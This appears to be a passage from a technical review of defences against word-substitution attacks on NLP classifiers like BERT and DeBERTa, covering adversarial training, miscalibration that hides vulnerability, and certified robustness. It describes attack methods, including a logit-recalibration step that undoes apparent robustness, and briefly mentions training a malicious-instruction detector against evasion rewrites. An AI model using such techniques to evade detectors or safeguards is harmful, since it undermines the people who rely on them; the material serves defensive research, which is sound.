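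*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, a method that starts from random mixtures. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. One setting controls whether most draws fall close to a single word or near the average of all the words. From each mixture, DNE takes several gradient steps that change the weights to raise the loss, and it trains on every point along the way.

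DNE also mixes words when it classifies a new text. It makes 16 randomly mixed copies and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has already replaced "great" with "fine", these copies mix "fine" with its own synonyms, some of which may not be on the list for "great". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that includes synonyms of synonyms. On IMDB under the genetic attack, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 30.4% without this expansion, and to 66.0% without averaging over several copies.

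ASCC, short for Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, searches for a single damaging mixture per word. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compute the weights by applying softmax to unrestricted numbers, so a gradient step can never leave the hull. They also subtract a multiple of the entropy of the weights,

$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j,$$

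from the quantity that the search tries to maximise. The entropy is 1.10 for an equal mixture of three words and zero for a single word, so the penalty pushes the search towards real words. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

Both methods greatly improved accuracy under attack in their original tests. Zhou and colleagues' LSTM went from 0% to 77.2% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. Dong and colleagues' LSTM went from 1.0% to 79.0% under a version of that attack with an extra fluency filter, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. Miyato and colleagues' method of training inside a ball reached only 20.1% under attack in Dong and colleagues' test.

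ASCC reduced clean accuracy more on BERT. On IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, so the defended model misclassified almost three times as many ordinary reviews.

Much of ASCC's benefit comes from the word vectors it learns. When Dong and colleagues copied these vectors into a new LSTM and trained the rest of the model normally, accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for ordinary GloVe vectors. Training on a mixture of synonyms updates all of their vectors, which can lead the classifier to treat them more similarly.

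### Defences under the same attack limits

In both papers, the defence trained on Alzantot and colleagues' synonyms, and the genetic attack chose its replacements from the same source. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues used different sources for attack and defence. The attackers mostly used synonym-adjusted vectors, while the defences that needed a synonym list took theirs from ordinary GloVe vectors. All the defended models were versions of BERT. The attackers could change up to 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% of those in an IMDB review.

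The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. SAFER averages a model's outputs over copies of the text with random synonym replacements.

| Defence | AG's News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
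| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

BERT trained with ASCC kept 70.2% accuracy on IMDB in Dong and colleagues' test, but only 19.4% under TextFooler here. Besides using a different list of substitutes, TextFooler could choose from up to 50 candidates per word, while the genetic attack's list had at most eight.

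FreeLB++, which needs no synonym list, had the highest accuracy in three of the four attack columns. It takes more gradient steps than FreeLB and sets no fixed limit on the perturbation. The number of steps therefore determines how far the search can go, since $t$ steps of size $\alpha$ cannot move a vector much further than $t\alpha$. In a separate test on AG's News, raising FreeLB's limit from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%. Li and colleagues, who developed FreeLB++, chose the number of steps separately for each dataset, which may have given their method some advantage.

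### When the attacker uses a different list

A defence can look robust because it was trained on the same words the attacker tries. If the list for "great" contains only "terrific", every mixture in the invented classifier has a logit between 1.8 and 2.3. Training then does not target the model's wrong answer to "a fine film", and an attacker whose list includes "fine" can still fool it. Li and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker and defender share a list, because a defender can't restrict the words an attacker uses.

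They tested this by giving three defences the attackers' list. These are the accuracies on AG's News under TextFooler, where the undefended model scored 19.1%:

| Defence | Attackers' list | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

With a different list from the attackers', DNE kept about 37% of its gain over the undefended model, and ASCC and SAFER kept about 46%. Even with the attackers' list, all three did worse than FreeLB++.

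The test may overstate the defences' gains, which might have been smaller if the two lists had overlapped less. About 70% of the words on the defenders' list were also in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms. On the other hand, the test may understate the gains, because the defenders' list was probably worse as well as different. Ordinary GloVe vectors place antonyms close together, so some of the lost accuracy may come from training on mixtures of words like "good" and "bad", which a better independent list would avoid.

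Yoo and Qi's results give some evidence that adversarial training can help against attacks that take their substitute words from a different source than the one used in training. On IMDB, A2T training reduced TextFooler's success rate by a relative 22%. The relative reduction was 19% for PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, and 62% for the particle swarm attack, which uses HowNet. But on MR, the reduction for PWWS was only 2%, so a defender can't count on training to help against other word sources.

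A defender could also use a longer list, but covering more words can lower clean accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave synonyms of synonyms more weight in one set of tests, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.6% to 78.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, agree with the objection. Their comparison of defences concentrates on methods that don't use synonym lists, and leaves out ASCC and DNE. Published scores have since risen. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports 84.4% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for Text-CRS, a 2024 defence, and a 6.2% improvement on that for its own method. Its undefended BERT has the same 92.1% and 10.3% as in Li and colleagues' tests, so the baseline may come from there. The defended scores are comparable only if the attack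 limits and word lists also match.

### Training texts written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence, so its changes need not come from a fixed list. Much of what researchers call synthetic training data is not made this way. The subtitle of Xu and colleagues' paper includes "Using LLMs to Create Synthetic Training Examples", but their defence makes its training texts by swapping single words, which it chooses at random, by word frequency or with the classifier's gradient.

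*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses language-model rewrites to adversarially train a detector of malicious instructions. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the training data consists of attempts to evade the detector, and 0 is ordinary training. The paper compares the rewrites with a method that changes each coordinate of a text's feature vector by at most $\varepsilon$. This method takes less computation because it doesn't rewrite the text, but the vectors of two texts with the same meaning may differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in some coordinates.

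Rewriting can change word order and phrasing as well as individual words, so it should cover attacks that a synonym list misses. But with more freedom to change the text, the language model may also change its meaning so that the original label is wrong, and the detector would then learn to flag harmless text.

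## When overconfidence makes a classifier look robust

A score-based attack can fail because the model's confidence hardly moves, even though texts that fool the model still exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues describe this problem in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They tripled a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler by changing only the formula that turns its logits into probabilities, which did not change its answer to any given text.

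### What temperature does to confidence

The formula is the softmax function with an added setting, the temperature $T$, which divides every logit:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a higher one makes them more equal. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the model predicts the same class at every temperature.

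With two classes, the probability changes with the logit at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}.$$

For "a great film", this rate is 0.12 at temperature 1 and about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ at temperature 0.05, where $p$ is almost exactly 1. Removing "film" lowers the probability by 0.041 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.05, the logits before and after the removal change from 1.8 and 1.5 to 36 and 30, and both probabilities are within $10^{-13}$ of 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so both probabilities round to 1 and the attacker sees no change.

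An attacker can still fool the invented classifier on this text, because replacing "great" with "fine" flips the answer at any temperature. The difficulty arises when an attack needs two changes, as with "a great terrific film":

| Text | Logit | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a great terrific film | 4.8 | 0.992 | 1 |
| a fine terrific film | 2.6 | 0.931 | 1 |
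| a great fine film | 2.1 | 0.891 | 1 |
| a fine fine film | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.119 |

A greedy attacker keeps only the changes that lower the probability. At temperature 1, either replacement does this on its own, so the attacker keeps it and tries the other. At 0.05, neither has a visible effect on its own, so the attacker gives up, even though "a fine fine film" fools the classifier at both temperatures.

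A very high temperature also hides changes, because it brings all the probabilities close together. With two classes, the probability of one class is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} + z/4T$, where $z$ is its logit minus the other's. Differences in probability are then tiny, but they stay roughly proportional to differences in $z$ until rounding removes them. This may be why low confidence disrupted most attacks less than high confidence did.

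Researchers who work on image classifiers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer finds them. With text, even a black-box attacker, who never computes a gradient, can have the same problem.

### Three times the accuracy from the same model

Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on the Rotten Tomatoes (MR) dataset. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks, averaged over several training runs.

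| Model | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Projected gradient training | 88.2% | 33.7% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 33.6% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| DeepWordBug augmentation | 87.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary training, overconfident outputs | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |

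The last row is the model from the first row with a low temperature. Its accuracy under TextFooler is far higher than that of any adversarially trained model in the table.

Adding DeepWordBug's texts to the training data raised accuracy by 17 points against DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points against the other three attacks. On a dataset of tweets sorted by emotion, the same augmentation raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 8.3% to 29.5% and slightly lowered it under TextFooler and PWWS.

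Raina and colleagues tested how overconfidence affects the search by comparing the order in which an attack ranked the words of each text before and after the rescaling. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The attacks therefore started with largely different words, although the model's predictions hadn't changed.

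Overconfidence should hurt an attack least where one replacement is enough, because an attacker can find that replacement by trying words in any order. The results fit this. TextFooler had 49% as many successes against the overconfident DeBERTa as against the original on Rotten Tomatoes, but only 14% as many on AG's News. Those figures are close to the shares of successful attacks on BERT that Xu and colleagues found needed only one replacement, 49% and 17%. The match is partly luck, since the same comparison on Rotten Tomatoes gives 61% for BERT instead of DeBERTa.

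### How training causes overconfidence by accident

A developer can produce the same effect without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this while testing Danskin's descent direction, a method from image research. Training against a single perturbation per text can make the model more vulnerable to others, so this method finds several and combines their gradients into one update. Their DeBERTa models trained this way averaged 99.97% confidence on unaltered text, compared with 97.08% after ordinary training.

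The cause was a step called gradient normalisation, which divides the gradient of the parameters by its length before each update:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Many training programs use clipping, which shortens only the gradients that exceed a limit. When Raina and colleagues replaced normalisation with clipping in the new method, average confidence fell to 97.16%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96%, so the overconfidence doesn't depend on adversarial training.

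They don't explain why normalisation has this effect, but the shape of the loss suggests a reason. In the invented classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is about 3,000 times smaller at a logit of 10 than at 1.8. Texts that a model already classifies confidently therefore have little influence on ordinary training. Normalisation gives a batch of such texts as much weight as a batch of difficult ones, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

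### How an attacker undoes it

An attacker who can read the logits can choose a different temperature. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the model's logits for a set of labelled texts, and find the temperature that minimises the average loss on them.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model's outputs rescaled with that temperature.
3. Submit the resulting texts to the original model.

The third step works because the rescaled and original models give the same answers. For example, an attacker who knows that the classifier divides its logits by 0.05 can divide them by 20 to recover the original values and see the effect of "film" again.

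This recalibration removed nearly all of the apparent robustness. For comparison, the ordinary model scored 17.8% under TextFooler and 20.1% under DeepWordBug.

| Overconfident model | TextFooler | After recalibration | DeepWordBug | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
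| Projected gradient training, normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| Danskin's descent direction | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

Projected gradient training kept a gain of about 5 points against DeepWordBug but none against TextFooler. Without gradient normalisation, recalibration changed its accuracy under TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug by less than 0.1 points, and the accuracy of FreeLB, ASCC and augmentation by at most 0.2 points. Overconfidence therefore does not explain the modest gains from these methods in the earlier table.

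Results without recalibration can rank two models in the wrong order. One version of the Danskin method, with three perturbations per text and three search steps for each, had 61.1% accuracy under the PWWS attack. A version with five perturbations and seven steps had 31.7%. After recalibration, the first version's accuracy fell to 23.1%, while the second's fell only to 29.9%.

Recalibrating underconfident models by minimising the loss hardly changed their confidence, which stayed at almost exactly 50%. Raina and colleagues therefore ran DeepWordBug on validation texts at different temperatures and picked the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy. This reduced accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%. The search takes many more queries than minimising the loss, and a service might detect so many similar texts, whereas minimising the loss only requires sending ordinary texts before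 the attack begins.

Both methods assume that the attacker gets the logits. An attacker can recover them from precise probabilities, but not from probabilities that have been rounded to 1. Reusing adversarial texts made against another model is a weaker alternative. TextFooler texts made against the ordinary DeBERTa lowered the Danskin model's accuracy only to 52.5%. An attack that uses only the predicted labels would avoid the problem. Developers have their own model's logits, so they can check a defence for this effect before relying on it.

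### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also raised the temperature during training as a defence. At temperature 200, a logit of 1.8 gives a probability of only 0.502, and reaching 0.858 requires a logit of 360. Training therefore pushes the logits much further apart. At test time the temperature goes back to 1, which makes the model extremely confident.

They suggest that the larger gap makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted class. A larger gap isn't enough on its own, because multiplying every logit by 200 widens the gap but leaves every prediction the same, including the wrong predictions on adversarial texts. For the explanation to hold, training would have to increase the gap on the original text by more than it increases the effect of a substitution. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

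These are the accuracies on Rotten Tomatoes after recalibration:

| Training | TextFooler, $T=1$ | TextFooler, $T=200$ | DeepWordBug, $T=1$ | DeepWordBug, $T=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% | 26.8% | 21.1% | 35.2% |
| Projected gradient | 17.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 25.2% | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 27.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| DeepWordBug augmentation | 22.4% | 26.9% | 37.4% | 36.4% |

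All of these models are supposed to use normalised gradients. But at temperature 1, the figures for FreeLB, ASCC and augmentation are the same, to two decimal places, as those from training without normalisation, so both sets probably come from the same runs.

Training at a high temperature improved nearly every result, and Raina and colleagues call it complementary to adversarial training. But ordinary training at temperature 200 did about as well as combining the two, so adding adversarial training brought little or no further benefit. The high temperature also lowered the ordinary model's clean accuracy from 88.6% to 87.6%.

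The gain also depends on the dataset and the amount of training data. On AG's News with the full training set, raising the temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training data, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. On the emotion dataset, temperature 20 made almost no difference.

Without recalibration, the DeBERTa model trained at temperature 200 would have appeared to reach 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler instead of 26.8%. Its gain over ordinary training would have appeared to be about 38 points, when it was actually about 8.

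### A benchmark that may include the illusion

In January 2025, Wang and Lin published a benchmark in which temperature methods did much better than other defences. They used each full test set instead of a small sample, and covered paraphrase detection and reasoning as well as sentiment. The table gives their accuracies for BERT on SST-2 and their training times for RoBERTa on the same dataset, as multiples of ordinary training time. The TextBugger attack combines misspellings with word substitutions.

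| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1 |
| Projected gradient training | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6 |
| Token-aware training (TAVAT) | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 1.2 |
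| Training at temperature 10 | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 1.1 |
| Entropy-based temperature | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1 |

Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling much below a set level. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1. The embedding-space methods added 2 to 4 points under TextFooler and took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long to train. On MRPC, a smaller dataset, projected gradient training took 10.2 times as long.

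The last method is Wang and Lin's own, and adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = 10 + 0.5 \, H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the model assigns every class the same probability. With two classes it is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain the extra 1.6 points, which could be variation between training runs.

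Wang and Lin say the temperature methods counter the illusion of robustness, but they describe no recalibration at test time. They ran the attacks with the default settings of the TextAttack library. If their models also divided the logits by 10 during the attacks, confidence would have been close to normal and the results could be genuine. But the paper describes the higher temperature only as part of training, and a model trained at a high temperature and tested at temperature 1 needs recalibration.

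A comparison on Rotten Tomatoes suggests that much of the gain is an illusion. In Wang and Lin's tests, training BERT at temperature 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 35.3%. Raina and colleagues used the same type of model, dataset and training temperature, but after recalibration accuracy rose only from 21.0% to 25.9%. The starting points differ so much that the attacks can't have been equally strong. But Wang and Lin's attack did more damage to the undefended model, so it should also have done more damage to a defended one, unless something was disrupting its search.

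The query counts also fit this explanation. TextBugger needed an average of 96 queries against the BERT model trained at temperature 10 on SST-2, and 41 to 46 against the undefended model and the other defences. A more robust model can also take more queries to attack, but probably not that many more. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that removes the most dominant direction from each text's internal vectors. The model with this defence had 47.2% accuracy under TextBugger, not far below the 50.9% for temperature training, but the attack needed an average of only 59 queries.

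On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the advantage of a fixed high temperature nearly disappeared. RoBERTa scored 58.0% under TextFooler without a defence, 59.2% with temperature training and 62.3% with token-aware training. The attack used only about 16 queries per question, which left much less of a search to disrupt.

If Wang and Lin did not recalibrate, their results don't show that temperature training is the strongest defence in the table. The results could still support a more modest claim about training time. If the real gain on SST-2 were about 5 points, as in Raina and colleagues' test of BERT, accuracy under TextFooler would be about 12%. Token-aware training reaches a similar accuracy but takes roughly four times as long.

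The small differences between the embedding-space methods aren't reliable either. When Wang and colleagues repeated the BERT tests on SST-2 later in 2025, projected gradient training scored 12.6% under TextFooler instead of 8.7%, which moved it from just behind token-aware training to just ahead. They left the temperature methods out of that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the 41.6% was real.

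## Proving that no listed substitution changes the prediction

An attack test can find texts on which a classifier fails, but its search may miss changes that would fool the classifier, so it can't prove that the classifier is safe on the rest. A certificate is a proof that no change from a stated set alters the prediction for a given text, so it holds however good the attacker's search is.

### How much an attack can miss

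Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, compared an exhaustive search with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to replace. They trained small character-level CNNs on film-review sentences and allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. The exhaustive search checked up to 1.4 million versions of a single sentence.

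| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained model looked the most robust under HotFlip, the attack it had trained against, but exhaustive search fooled it on most sentences. HotFlip failed to change the prediction for "you've seen them a million times", for example, although replacing "seen" with "sern" would have changed it.

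The gap was much smaller for synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions. The adversarially trained model scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under exhaustive search. The model trained with interval bounds scored 76.5% under exhaustive search, but its clean accuracy was 81.7%, against 85.0% for the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training can therefore do nearly as well as a method designed for proofs when an attacker has few options.

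Checking every combination of substitutions can prove that none changes the prediction, but long texts have too many combinations to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a synonym list that gives the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ versions.

### Putting the substitutes in a box

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which replaces the search with arithmetic on ranges. For each coordinate of a word's vector, they find the lowest value $\ell$ and the highest value $u$ among the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted vector. They then compute the range of each number in the next layer. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and constant $b$, the new limits are

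$$\ell' = W^+\ell + W^-u + b, \qquad u' = W^+u + W^-\ell + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. If a function never decreases, it is enough to apply it to both ends of the range. An LSTM also multiplies numbers together, and the extremes of a product are always among the four products of the endpoints. The last layer gives a range for the logit. If the whole range is on the correct side of zero, no combination of listed substitutions can change the answer.

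Suppose the constant in the invented classifier is −0.5 instead of −1, and an attacker may replace "great" with "fine" or "terrific" in "a great film":

| Vector in place of "great" | Logit |
|---|---|
| "great" (1.0, 0.5) | 2.3 |
| "terrific" (1.2, 0.6) | 2.8 |
| "fine" (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Worst corner of the box (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 |

The lowest logit an attacker can reach is 0.1, so no listed substitution changes the prediction. But the box also contains a corner with the first coordinate of "fine" and the second coordinate of "terrific". The logit there is −0.2, so the proof fails, even though no word has this vector and it lies outside the convex hull of the three words. Because a proof can fail when no attack exists, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

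Jia and colleagues tightened the boxes by first transforming the word vectors in a way learned during training. In the example, the classifier could replace each vector $(a, b)$ with the single number $3a - b$. "Great" becomes 2.5, "fine" 0.3 and "terrific" 3.0, so the box is the range from 0.3 to 3.0. The lowest logit is now exactly 0.1, so the proof succeeds. Without this step, they could certify at most 52.2% of IMDB reviews with a CNN, compared with about 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

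Huang and colleagues computed their boxes after the first layer instead of before it. They ran every version of a sentence with one change through that layer, then took the lowest and highest value of each output. The invented classifier has only one layer, so this also gives exactly 0.1. To cover up to $\delta$ changes, they multiplied the effect of each single change on the input vectors by $\delta$. The convex hull of the results contains every combination of up to $\delta$ changes, but also many vectors that don't correspond to any sentence.

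### Training on the upper bound

An ordinary model usually has ranges too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues included the bound in training. They minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\, L + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss the ranges allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. For "a great film" with the original box, $L$ is 0.10 and $L_{\text{upper}}$ is 0.80. In the min-max formula, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum from below, by finding a bad text. This method approximates it from above. The boxes started at zero size and grew during training, because using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

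These are the results for a CNN on IMDB. The genetic attack used the same substitutions as the certificate.

| Training | Clean | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random versions per text | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last model, the accuracy against the best possible attacker using this list is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the model trained on random versions, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Computing the certificate took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took over three hours.

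Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, and the model classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly. On SNLI, where the texts are short, the benefit over training on random versions was smaller. A simple model that adds up word vectors scored 75.0% under attack with interval bounds and 68.5% with random versions.

Interval bounds also work poorly in deep networks. The calculation treats each layer's inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use with BERT.

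### Voting over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the classifier's predictions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words in a text with related words, classifies many such copies, and returns the most common prediction.

Suppose the invented classifier has its original constant of −1 and so misclassifies "a fine film". The smoothed version replaces "great" with "great", "fine" or "terrific", each with probability one third. The classifier labels two of the three resulting sentences positive, so the smoothed prediction is "positive". If an attacker submits "a fine film", the smoothed version draws from the same three words, so the vote is again two to one and the attack fails.

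In this example, all three words have the same list of random replacements. In a large vocabulary, the lists of two synonyms may only partly overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of the $i$-th word's list that also appears on the list of one of its permitted synonyms. Whichever synonyms the attacker chooses, no class's share of the vote can change by more than

$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The attacker could move $q$ of the vote from the correct class to the runner-up, so the proof succeeds if the correct class leads by more than $2q$. For example, if 20 words each have an overlap of 99% and the rest have full overlap, $q$ is 0.18. With two classes, the proof then succeeds if the correct class has more than 68% of the vote.

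The true shares are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimated them from 5,000 random copies of each text. With two classes, the lead has to be 4.6 points larger to keep the chance of a false certificate below 1%. They also trained the classifier on randomly altered texts so it would classify the copies well.

The length of the replacement lists determines the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. These are the results for a CNN on IMDB:

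| Maximum words per list | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Longer lists overlap more, but they also include less closely related words, which make the copies harder to classify. With lists of up to 100 words, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Ye and colleagues did not attack the smoothed BERT, but apart from sampling errors, no attack limited to their listed synonyms could lower its accuracy below that figure. Without a defense, BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under TextFooler. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was only 24.9%, though this was well above the 14.0% for Jia and colleagues' method.

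Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own test and 79.7% in Ye and colleagues' test, with a different synonym list. The causal-intervention method certified 76.5% on IMDB in its own paper and between 82.4% and 84.8% in *Text-CRS* (2023). A higher figure may only mean that the attacker had fewer or closer synonyms to choose from. The approach works with any classifier, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models.

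### Growth bounds

A growth bound matrix limits how fast a model's outputs can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from July 2025, defines it as a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$, in absolute value, at every possible input. If a substitution changes the coordinates by $\delta_j$, then

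$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

In the invented classifier, the entries for each word are 3 and 1. Replacing "great" with "fine" changes the two coordinates by 0.8 and 0.2, so the logit can fall by at most 2.6. With the constant at −0.5, the guaranteed minimum is 2.3 − 2.6 = −0.3, slightly worse than the box's. The logit actually falls by 2.2. The bound is too large because it treats the change in the second coordinate as lowering the logit, when that change raises it.

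Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive. In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, in *S-GBT*, added a smooth growth bound tensor, which limits the second derivatives in the same way. Their bound on the change in an output is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

They describe the result as tighter certified robustness. But the first sum is already a valid bound, so adding a second, nonnegative sum can only loosen it. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the gradient at the actual text instead of the largest gradient anywhere. Penalising them might still make a model more robust in practice.

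Both papers also describe accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. The "84.3% certified robust accuracy" in the 2025 paper is an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the particle swarm attack, and the 90.7% in the 2026 paper is a CNN's accuracy under the same attack on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. Neither paper reports how many texts its bound actually certifies. These are the CNN results:

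| Training | IMDB: clean | IMDB: particle swarm | Yahoo: clean | Yahoo: particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| With second derivatives, as published | 79.4% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% |
| With second derivatives, share of all texts | 79.4% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 57.4% |

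The published figures for the newer method are higher than its clean accuracy because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts the model had classified correctly. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the last row. The 2025 paper describes attacking randomly chosen test texts, so its figures probably cover all texts. If so, adding second derivatives lowered accuracy under attack in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack. The growth bound matrix itself did well and did not reduce the CNN's clean accuracy.

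### Certificates for edits

Interval bounds need inputs of fixed length, so they don't extend easily to insertions and deletions. The convolutional classifiers that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained for character edits use a limit similar to a growth bound. If one edit can change the top class's lead over another class by at most $G$, the prediction is safe for

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{lead}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

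edits, using the class that gives the smallest $k$. They calculate a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. During training, they divide each layer's output by its own limit, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. A lead of 2.5 is then enough to certify two edits.

On AG's News, their classifier's accuracy fell from 74.8% on clean text to 62.2% when Charmer made one edit. Exhaustive search lowered it to 62.1%, so Charmer found almost every failure, unlike HotFlip in Huang and colleagues' test. The new certificate guaranteed a much lower accuracy, 38.8%, and took a hundredth of a second per text. A version of the interval method adapted to insertions certified 29.1% and took about 32 seconds per text.

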